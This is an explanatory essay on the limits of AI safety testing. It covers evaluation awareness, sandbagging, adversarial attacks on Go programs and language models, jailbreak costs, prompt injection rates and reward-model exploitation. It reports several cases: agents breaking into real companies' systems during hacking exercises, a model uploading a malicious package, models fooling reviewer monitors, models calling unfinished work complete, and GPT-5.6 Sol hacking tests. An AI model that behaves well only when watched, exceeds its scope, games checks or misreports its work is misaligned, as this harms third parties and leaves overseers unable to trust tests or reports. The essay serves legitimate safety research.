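The safety results come from tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. This can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behavior in scenarios that look like tests, the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" fits the examples as well as "behave well" does. Moving from testing to real use is then a distribution shift, and more testing of the same sort won't reveal the problem, as it could after a move to a new hospital or a new set of tools.

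Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research, whose results appear in Astra's system card, found that Astra voiced such thoughts in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest effort level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

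A test can be much less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. As a rough illustration, suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs. Ordinarily, this would make a true rate of misbehavior above 0.3% unlikely. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs and behaves differently when it doesn't, only 40 runs are evidence of its behavior in real use, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The actual loss of information may be smaller, because a model that mentions a possible test may behave no differently, or larger, because models may notice a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models tend to distinguish evaluations from real use and whether they are able to.

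Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by suppressing that recognition. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model's measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Some of that increase may be a side effect of the alteration rather than behavior the model had been holding back, but the zero still understated the model's misalignment.

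Some evidence about Astra points the other way. In the replayed coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Replaying real work also makes a test harder to spot. When asked to pick the genuine record from a pair, another model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

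Models can also mistake real use for a test. In cybersecurity exercises during 2026, Claude was told it was in a simulation but was connected to the real internet, and it acted against real systems. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. AISI couldn't tell how far a belief that it was in a simulation explained Astra's attacks, because Astra often suspected this, sometimes correctly. If Astra attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the 12% overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies judged that they were in a simulation and were wrong.

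Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test measures skill, because a model that always tries its best will perform equally well in tests and in real use. The exception is a model that deliberately does badly. Astra can do this without being caught by monitors designed to look for it, at least when researchers instruct it to, so a poor result on a dangerous skill is no longer firm evidence that a model lacks that skill.

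## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A model that behaves the same in tests and in real use can pass every test and still fail against an attacker, because testers estimate how often it fails on average, while an attacker keeps searching for the worst input they can find.

### What a search costs

Rarity protects a system only as far as searching is expensive. If a share $q$ of the inputs an attacker might try would work, and each try costs $c$, the average cost of finding one is

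$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

An attacker guessing at random needs a million tries on average to find a failure in the model that fails on one input in a million, which costs 10,000 dollars at one cent per try. An attacker whose guesses are a hundred times more likely to succeed pays only 100 dollars on average. The model's failure rate on ordinary inputs is the same in both cases, so testers can't learn from that rate how much an attack would cost.

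An attacker who finds a reusable input only has to search once and can share the result. Developers can make the search harder by watching for attempts and closing attackers' accounts. If each try has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, a search of 1,000 tries would lose the attacker about ten accounts. But developers can't watch what people do with a model they have downloaded.

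### Image classifiers and Go programs

The problem first became well known in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, pictures that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too slight for people to notice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, reviews the following decade of defenses. By then the best ordinary classifier labelled 91% of the pictures in a standard test correctly. One of the best defended classifiers was guaranteed to be correct on 77.8% of pictures under a tiny alteration. Under an alteration three times as large, which people still couldn't see, the figure fell to 54.6%, lower than the 62% that a well-known program from 2012 had scored on unaltered pictures.

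Systems that outperform people can still make such mistakes, though many researchers had hoped otherwise. Go was a favorable test for that hope, because Go programs far surpass human players, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the programs are built to withstand an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

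The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late. Human experts can learn this strategy and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Gleave reports that the adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo looked further ahead by examining 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

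*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses against the trick, which novices can easily learn to counter. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The first defense, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add hand-made examples of the trick to the program's training. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and the third was to build a program on a different type of neural network. The first two worked against the adversaries they were meant to stop. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers.

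| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| December 2023, hand-made examples | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024, more hand-made examples | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

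The defenses helped somewhat, since adversaries won less often against the defended programs when the programs searched deeply. But most successful attacks were variants of the same ring trick, with differences that people find trivial. The programs had learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against itself may never explore such positions.

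A system can therefore be far above human level on average and still fail almost every time against the right opponent. KataGo easily beats people who play normally. Its weakness matters only when the opponent has searched for it or learned it from someone who did.

### Irrelevant details in mathematics problems

Language models' skills have weak points too. Suppose a problem asks how many apples a grocer has left after selling 5 of his 12, and mentions that his brother has 7 pears. A person ignores the pears, but a model may include them in the calculation. On a set of school problems in Bangla, *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), one small model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost less, 14 to 20 percentage points, but used about five times as much text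 per problem as ordinary models.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined how this happens in a small reasoning model, using simple arithmetic problems with misleading details added. The model gave far more weight to the irrelevant words when it got an answer wrong than when it got one right. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the extra details enter the calculation rather than just making the problem longer.

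These additions weren't chosen by searching for each model's worst case, so the drops are closer to distribution-shift failures, and an attacker could probably do more damage. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats the problem as an attack and reports that inserted distractions cut accuracy by up to 60%. Further training raised one small model's score from 4.9% to 57.8% on competition problems with distractions. The Go results give reason to doubt that this gain would survive a new search for attacks. All of these models are older or smaller than the best current ones, which may be much harder to distract.

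### How long safeguards hold out

Developers train commercial models to refuse forbidden requests, and they may also run separate programs that screen requests, answers and sometimes the model's reasoning. Evaluators measure the strength of these combined safeguards by how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that succeeds on a wide range of forbidden requests.

UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards on biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the group that plays the attacker), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that biological safeguards took five hours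 to break, while those on other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had broken the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier tests covered different models and subjects, so this figure doesn't show whether the required effort is still rising. Hours of expert work may also be becoming a less useful measure, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

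FAR.AI instead estimated the cost of searching for jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance on each of four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which ranged from chemical weapons to hacking.

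| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over 14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over 14,000 |

Expertise made each try on Grok about 12 times as likely to work, raising the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77%. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently.

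The zeros are encouraging but limited evidence. Up to about 0.3% of such jailbreaks could work even though none succeeded in 1,000 random tries, and the $14,000 is an estimated minimum cost for a search of this kind. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, as AISI's automated technique does. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result means the two models withstood the particular attacks it ran.

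Greater capability doesn't seem to bring stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defense. Grok's history fits this explanation. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many as before, or more, in the other four areas. A capable model can also have almost no defenses. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

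So the effort an attacker needs has risen sharply for the best-defended models and subjects but hardly at all for others. Because attackers can choose which model to use, the least-defended model that can do the job matters more than the average one.

### Planted instructions and repeated attempts

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. The attacker may get many attempts, either by trying again on one agent or by planting text where many agents will read it.

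The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. For some rival models it reached 92%.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate is close to this prediction after ten attempts but only 63% after a hundred. This suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, just as an agent can fail one task every time and pass another every time. Repeating an attack is therefore less effective than it would be if attempts were independent, though a 63% success rate still means protection is poor.

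The success of an attack also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A success rate for prompt injection is of little use to an agent's owner without a description of what the agent can read and do.

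Newer models resist prompt injection better. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. In a Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, which is a fair comparison and a substantial drop. The 2.0% should not be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, because the tests may not be the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

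The 129 clean scenarios are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios, and an attacker can look for a different kind. Still, the trend is clearly downward. Developers have a strong commercial reason to work on this problem because an injected agent harms the customer who pays for it, whereas the harm from a jailbreak mostly falls on other people.

### What a jailbreak shows

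AISI found that the forbidden information it extracted with jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Further training can also remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its skills intact. In both cases safety behaviors fail while capabilities largely survive, which counts against the sceptic's hope that a system whose restraint has broken down will also be incompetent.

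A jailbreak shows what a determined person can obtain from a model, but it is poor evidence of what the model does unprompted. A model that an expert can jailbreak in 10 minutes might never offer a dangerous recipe in a billion ordinary conversations. Excellent defenses against jailbreaks also would not necessarily stop a model from misusing a password it found during a routine task. For example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's hacking exercise without being jailbroken.

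Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference well because they are the same model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of these for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. A member of the public who got past Fable's safeguards would get roughly the help vetted users can already get. That would be a serious security failure, but we would learn nothing new about the model's aims from it.

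A successful jailbreak isn't always dangerous. After a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. AISI also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down such reports, but the distinction between successful and dangerous jailbreaks is sound, because a success rate counts answers that break the rules, including some that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

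### When the AI is the one under attack

The symmetry claim is right that both sides have worst-case failures. People searched for ways to defeat KataGo's play and chatbots' refusals and found them, and in both cases patches for known attacks often failed against new ones. There is no common scale for comparing a lost game of Go with seven hours of work on a jailbreak, so the evidence shows that the two face different attackers but not that they are equally fragile.

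People who want forbidden help from a model try to get past its refusals while keeping its skills intact. They can open an account, try as often as the developer allows, and see each result immediately. Other people attack an AI system's skills because they want it to fail at its task. Today most of them have something to gain from fooling it, like the job applicant who hid text in a CV. But if an AI system acted against human wishes, everyone trying to stop it would have a reason to look for flaws in its skills.

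Early tests suggest this could work. SecurityWeek reports that leading AI agents into decoys and dead ends with deceptive prompts cut the success of their attacks by up to 91%. Even a much smaller effect could ruin a long plan if it made mistakes more likely on the steps that people are watching. An agent's error rate on ordinary work is a poor guide to its error rate against opponents who choose the worst inputs for it.

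How much this protects people depends on their access to the system. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo as often as they liked. A company whose own model had gone wrong could search its copy just as thoroughly, but a hospital under attack by an unknown agent would have no copy to practise on and very little time. Other people can learn to exploit a weakness, as human players did with the ring trick, but somebody has to find it first. The defenders also have to know they are under attack, and an agent that hides its actions may finish before they start looking.

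### AI systems that judge other AI systems

Gleave argues that fragile skills can also cause safety failures less directly. Developers often train one AI system with help from another. Most commonly, people rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training is itself a search for high-scoring inputs to the reward model. If some bad outputs also score highly, training can find them, even when nobody intends an attack and the main model has no plan to deceive.

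The Go results suggest how little effort this might take. Against an undefended KataGo, an adversary that started from random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. Against a hardened version it took 6%. There is direct evidence from language models as well, since reward models have given high scores to gibberish. Developers commonly limit the problem by training the main model to maximise

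$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an output $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to familiar outputs, where the judge is more reliable, but also limits how much it can improve.

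On this view, the danger depends on how developers use the judge's verdicts. Gleave rates it high when the main model is rewarded for output the judge approves, and lower when the main model only imitates examples. An AI auditor that inspects a finished model is also fairly safe, because the model has had no training in fooling it. But if a model fails the audit and its developers adjust the training and try again, they may select for a model that fools the auditor.

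Gleave concedes that most adversarial examples look like plain incompetence and doesn't expect a tricked AI system to cause a catastrophe directly. The worry is that an AI judge will be tricked into approving a capable system with the wrong aims, so that the judge's incompetence leads to a safety failure in the other system.

One reader replied that the usual training method doesn't need a robust judge, because the judge only has to be right about the outputs the main model currently produces. If the main model starts to exploit a flaw in the judge, the resulting outputs appear among those that people rate, and training on these ratings corrects the judge. A fragile judge therefore requires more human ratings, though larger models seem to need fewer. The reader added that the penalty on drift helps, and that a newer method, direct preference optimization, doesn't use a separate reward model.

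Gleave partly agreed, accepting that regular human feedback makes the method fail more gently. But the method could take an enormous amount of extra work if people had to correct nearly every flaw one by one, and other systems had remained vulnerable after adversarial training. Making a model much better than people at some task may also take far more training than people have time to rate, so developers would have to rely on the judge for long stretches. The reader saw no specific reason to expect the favorable trend in ratings to reverse.

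Who is right depends on whether people can recognize a bad output and whether correcting one flaw also fixes similar ones. The reader's argument is strong for tasks like summarizing an article, where people can spot gibberish and have time to rate many examples. The Go experiments favor Gleave on the second question, since variants of the same trick still worked after nine rounds of correction. But KataGo, like the agent in CoinRun, began with no knowledge, and a language model may generalize better from corrections. Neither side has evidence about a judge whose human supervisors can no longer tell good work from bad.

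Gleave's preferred remedy is to design training that tolerates a fallible judge. Developers could use several independent checks of different kinds, so that an output that wrongly passes one may fail the others. They could also return the main model to an earlier state whenever people catch it exploiting the judge, correct the judge, and resume training. The main model would then not keep what it had learned from the exploit, but developers would have to repeat part of the training each time.

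## Working out which kind of failure occurred

Returning a model to an earlier state and correcting its judge helps only if the developers know what went wrong. Often they have only the record of one bad run. Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files. The log lists the agent's actions but doesn't show whether it would do the same tomorrow, whether an earlier mistake led it there, whether the setting confused it, or whether someone tricked it. Four tests can narrow down which kind of failure occurred, if the developers kept the exact input, the model version and the surrounding software.

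### Repeat the run

The easiest test is to run the same input many times. If the agent deletes the files every time, the cause is systematic rather than random. If it deletes them only sometimes, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of $p(x, n)$, the chance of failure on that input at that length. The estimate should exclude the original run, which the developers are investigating only because it failed.

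A few repeats are rarely enough to show that a failure was a one-off. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and in nine runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. Someone who saw one of those nine runs and repeated the exercise five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no further failures, and might have dismissed the first as a one-off. As a rule of thumb, $k$ clean repeats make a true failure rate above $3/k$ unlikely, so it takes about 300 clean repeats to make a rate above 1% unlikely.

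A failure that occurs on every run could come from a missing skill, an unfamiliar setting or an attack, and repeating the run doesn't show which. Repetition also works badly for agents on the live internet, because websites change between runs and the first run may itself have changed them.

### Restart from a midpoint

The developers can also keep the log up to step $m$, let the model continue from there many times, and record the share $V(m)$ of continuations that fail. This share equals the ordinary failure rate at the start of the run and reaches 1 by the end of a failed run. To work out which kind of failure occurred, the developers need to look at where it rose.

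Suppose $V$ is 5% at the start, 6% after 200 steps, 70% after 220 and 95% after 400. Something between steps 200 and 220 caused most of the rise. Perhaps the agent wrote down the wrong folder in a note. If $V$ had risen gradually over hundreds of steps, many small errors would have added up. If it had stayed near 5% until the moment of the deletion, the cause would have been a single slip. When there is one sharp rise, you can find it in a 2,000-step run by halving the interval about 11 times.

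Anthropic used restarts in September 2026 to study the incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In one of them, an unreleased research model recognized the name of a real company and broke off its attack. When the researchers restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it broke off in only 5.5% of the continuations. It never broke off when the company name was made up, and it always did when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. The apparent safety behavior did depend on evidence that the company was real, but it occurred in the original run mostly by luck.

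The chance that the model stops during a longer run depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would probably stop within 130 actions. But if the same line of reasoning drove every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Restarts also showed that an instruction's effect can weaken within a few turns, long before the software drops it from the context window. The researchers took points in Mythos 5's run just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

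A model restarted in this test reads a record of its own misconduct and may continue the misconduct simply because the record leads toward it, so a high $V(m)$ doesn't show that the model would often have reached step $m$. The test also can't restore the outside world to its earlier state. In the longer replays, Anthropic had another Claude model make up the responses of the websites and servers, which may have changed the behavior it was studying.

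### Move the task to a familiar setting

If an agent fails on a hospital's records but succeeds when the same records arrive in a standard format, the setting caused the failure. Adding the hospital's peculiarities back one at a time can then show which one is responsible. If the agent fails with both formats, it may lack the skill, or training may have taught it a bad habit.

Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while describing the internet as a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases during the incident. So the model could recognize a real system, but something about the long run kept it from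 using that ability.

Outsiders seldom know what a model's training contained, so they have to guess which settings are familiar. The familiar version of a task may also be easier, as when it replaces 20,000 patient records with a tidy table of 20. And if the model behaves better because the tidy version looks like a test, the developers may wrongly attribute the improvement to the format.

### Find out who chose the input

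Reruns cannot show whether an attacker was involved, because the same text produces the same behavior whether or not someone wrote it as a trap. The evidence is outside the run, so investigators can check who wrote the web page the agent read, whether one account sent hundreds of nearly identical requests, and whether the prompt matches a jailbreak already in circulation.

Rewording the input gives only weak evidence of which kind of failure occurred. Inputs that someone found by searching often stop working after a small change, but Angell and colleagues found that ordinary requests can be just as sensitive to wording. The kind of failure can also change over time, because once a log of an accidental failure becomes public, anyone can reuse the input on purpose.

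### How one kind leads to another

The tests often point to more than one cause, because one kind of failure can bring on another. A long run is a common way of getting into unfamiliar territory. Suppose an agent slips at 0.1% of steps while it is on familiar ground, and after a slip it is so lost that it gets every remaining step wrong. A slip at step $i$ of $n$ then spoils about $n-i$ steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

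$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e\,(n-i) \approx \frac{e\,n^2}{2}.$$

Over 100 steps that comes to about five, compared with 0.1 if the agent recovers immediately. The damage grows with the square of the task's length, even though the error rate in familiar states stays the same. An agent that practises recovering from its own mistakes avoids most of this damage, because the states that follow a mistake are then familiar too.

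This can happen without the agent making a mistake. Anthropic's research model worked on its assigned target until the exercise automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. With the task now impossible, the model went looking for the missing target and ended up breaking into unrelated companies' systems. When the researchers added an instruction allowing the model to end the task if the environment had failed, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. A short run would never have reached the point where the model needed that instruction.

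An attacker can exploit random variation more simply by repeating a request. If a forbidden request works 2% of the time, 35 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. A developer could prevent this by fixing the random draw, so that the same request always gets the same answer. But about 2% of wordings might then work every time, for anyone who copied them, so the change is worthwhile only if those wordings are hard to find.

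Copies of one model share whatever faults its training left in it. Suppose two copies check the same document, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that a copy misreads document $x$. If their random draws are independent, the chance that both misread a document chosen at random is

$$\overline{p^2} = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$ over documents and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is how much it varies between them. If a copy has a 10% chance of misreading every document, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If it always misreads one document in ten and never the rest, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and a hundred more copies would not help.

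One copy can also mislead another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research often has one copy of a model review another's work. He reports that write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that a task was complete when it wasn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Similarly, an Anthropic monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced it that the internet was simulated.

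Shared faults weaken the argument that random errors will keep copies from working towards the same harmful end. In another of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company without communicating with each other. The company was reachable from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional target, and in each run the model took this to mean that the company was in scope. A systematic fault can therefore lead copies to do the same harm without any plan. Shared faults also help defenders, because a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

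### Failures of skill and failures of aim

Even when developers know what triggered a failure, they may not know whether the system was unable to do what they wanted (a failure of skill) or was able to but did something else (a failure of aim). Ozy Brennan's *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, published on Thing of Things, explains the difference with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might shoot inaccurately or misinterpret what its camera sees. Or perhaps every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one.

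The drone that can't aim kills people only by accident, and marksmanship training makes it safer. The same training makes the drone that targets people in hats deadlier, which is why two-dimensional robustness treats skills and goals separately. Testing on mannequins, some of them in hats, would show which failure occurred, because the drone with poor aim would scatter its shots while the one with the wrong goal would hit the mannequins in hats.

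Brennan argues that much of what looks like incompetence in AI systems is a failure of aim. Models invent facts, for example, partly because training rewarded guesses that happened to be right and gave them nothing for admitting ignorance. One reader objected that if every departure from what we want counts as misalignment, the term covers ordinary software bugs, when it was supposed to describe actively hostile machines. That warning about the word is fair, because a failure of aim needs no hostility and the label doesn't indicate how bad the aim is. But we can still use the distinction to predict whether more skill will make the failure better or worse.

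The distinction can also be much harder to draw than with mannequins. A drone that aims to shoot only soldiers, but takes anyone in a hat for a soldier, would fire at the same people as the drone that targets hats. A complete record of both drones' shots would not show which was which.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018, while studying how to infer people's preferences from their actions. Let $\pi$ be everything an agent would do in every situation, $R$ its goal, and $P$ the planner, meaning the way the agent turns a goal into actions, with all its limitations and biases. Then

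$$\pi = P(R).$$

Many different pairs of planner and goal produce the same behavior $\pi$. The agent could be a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what it does. It could have no goal and follow a fixed list of responses. It could even have the opposite of the goal it seems to have and always pick the worst action for achieving it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because each of these takes hardly any longer to describe than the behavior itself, and the true account of a person's goals and biases is probably more complicated. We therefore can't separate an agent's goals from its limitations by observing its behavior without further assumptions.

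Researchers who use the distinction accept the theorem but reply that they usually have additional evidence. People can often tell whether a colleague failed through incompetence or bad intent, and researchers can test AI systems by changing their prompts or fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples). If an operator tells both drones that the person in the hat is a child, the mistaken drone would probably hold its fire, while the other would probably still shoot.

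Prompting only partly gets around the theorem, because it shows what the system does in just one more situation, and $\pi$ already covers every situation. The drone's response is evidence about its aim only if we assume that a system that holds its fire when corrected was trying to spare civilians. That assumption is sensible for a simple drone, but less safe for a system that might behave well because it knows someone is checking.

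Fine-tuning adds a different kind of evidence because it changes the system. If a model fails at organic chemistry but succeeds after training on 20 examples, it almost certainly had the skill already, since 20 examples are too few to learn organic chemistry from. If it needs 100,000 examples, the training may have taught it the skill. This reasoning also depends on an assumption about how much a system can learn from a given amount of training, but researchers can test that assumption on other models.

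### Work that only looks finished

Greenblatt's main complaint is a harder case than the drone. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects that were difficult to check, and found that the models skipped the trickier parts, reported the work as complete and played down what was missing. When they cheated on very hard tasks, their reports usually didn't make the cheating clear. He describes this as seeking apparent success, meaning that the models try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well.

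When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. This is evidence against a mere lack of skill, since the model could evidently detect that the work was unfinished. But it may have checked only when he asked, in which case its earlier report was careless rather than misleading. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. He suspects the cause is a collection of habits that earned high marks in training on work the graders couldn't check well, and he sees no sign of deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal.

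The length of the run also matters. Opus 4.5 often declared its work finished just before its context window filled up, perhaps because running out of room had gone badly in training. Giving the half-finished project to a fresh copy with an empty window could help identify the cause. If the fresh copy completes the parts the first copy skipped, the first copy very likely had the skill to complete them too. If it skips the same parts, the length of the first run wasn't the cause.

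All this comes mainly from the experience of one researcher, who says he gives models unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar behavior to persist on work that experts find very hard to check.

### One model, three time horizons

METR had to decide what counts as success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

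Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

Suppose, for example, that out of ten runs on long tasks, the model passes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a shift of that size greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The lowest and highest estimates for Sol differ by a factor of 24, equivalent to 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

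The 11.3-hour estimate describes what Sol achieved without cheating, as far as METR could tell. It probably understates Sol's skill, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Any cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the figure, taken at face value, puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

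Leaving the runs out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon, so the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. The 270-hour figure measures how well Sol could get a passing mark by any means, and it is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

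None of the figures measures safety either. The gap between them shows that Sol cheated often enough on informative tasks to change the result, but not how often it would break rules in ordinary work. METR notes that the software's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often it cheats. To find out whether Sol cheated because it couldn't do a task, the testers could close the loophole and run the task again. If Sol then solved it honestly, the cheating was a failure of aim alone. If it failed, it lacked the skill, but the cheating was still a failure of aim because Sol could have reported that it was stuck.

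METR's usual method counts a run as a failure whether Sol wrote a broken program or found the hidden tests and concealed an exploit in its submission. That makes sense for estimating what a model can do honestly. But a sceptic who reads the low success rate as evidence that the model is too incompetent to be dangerous is overlooking that some of those failures were among its most competent misbehavior.

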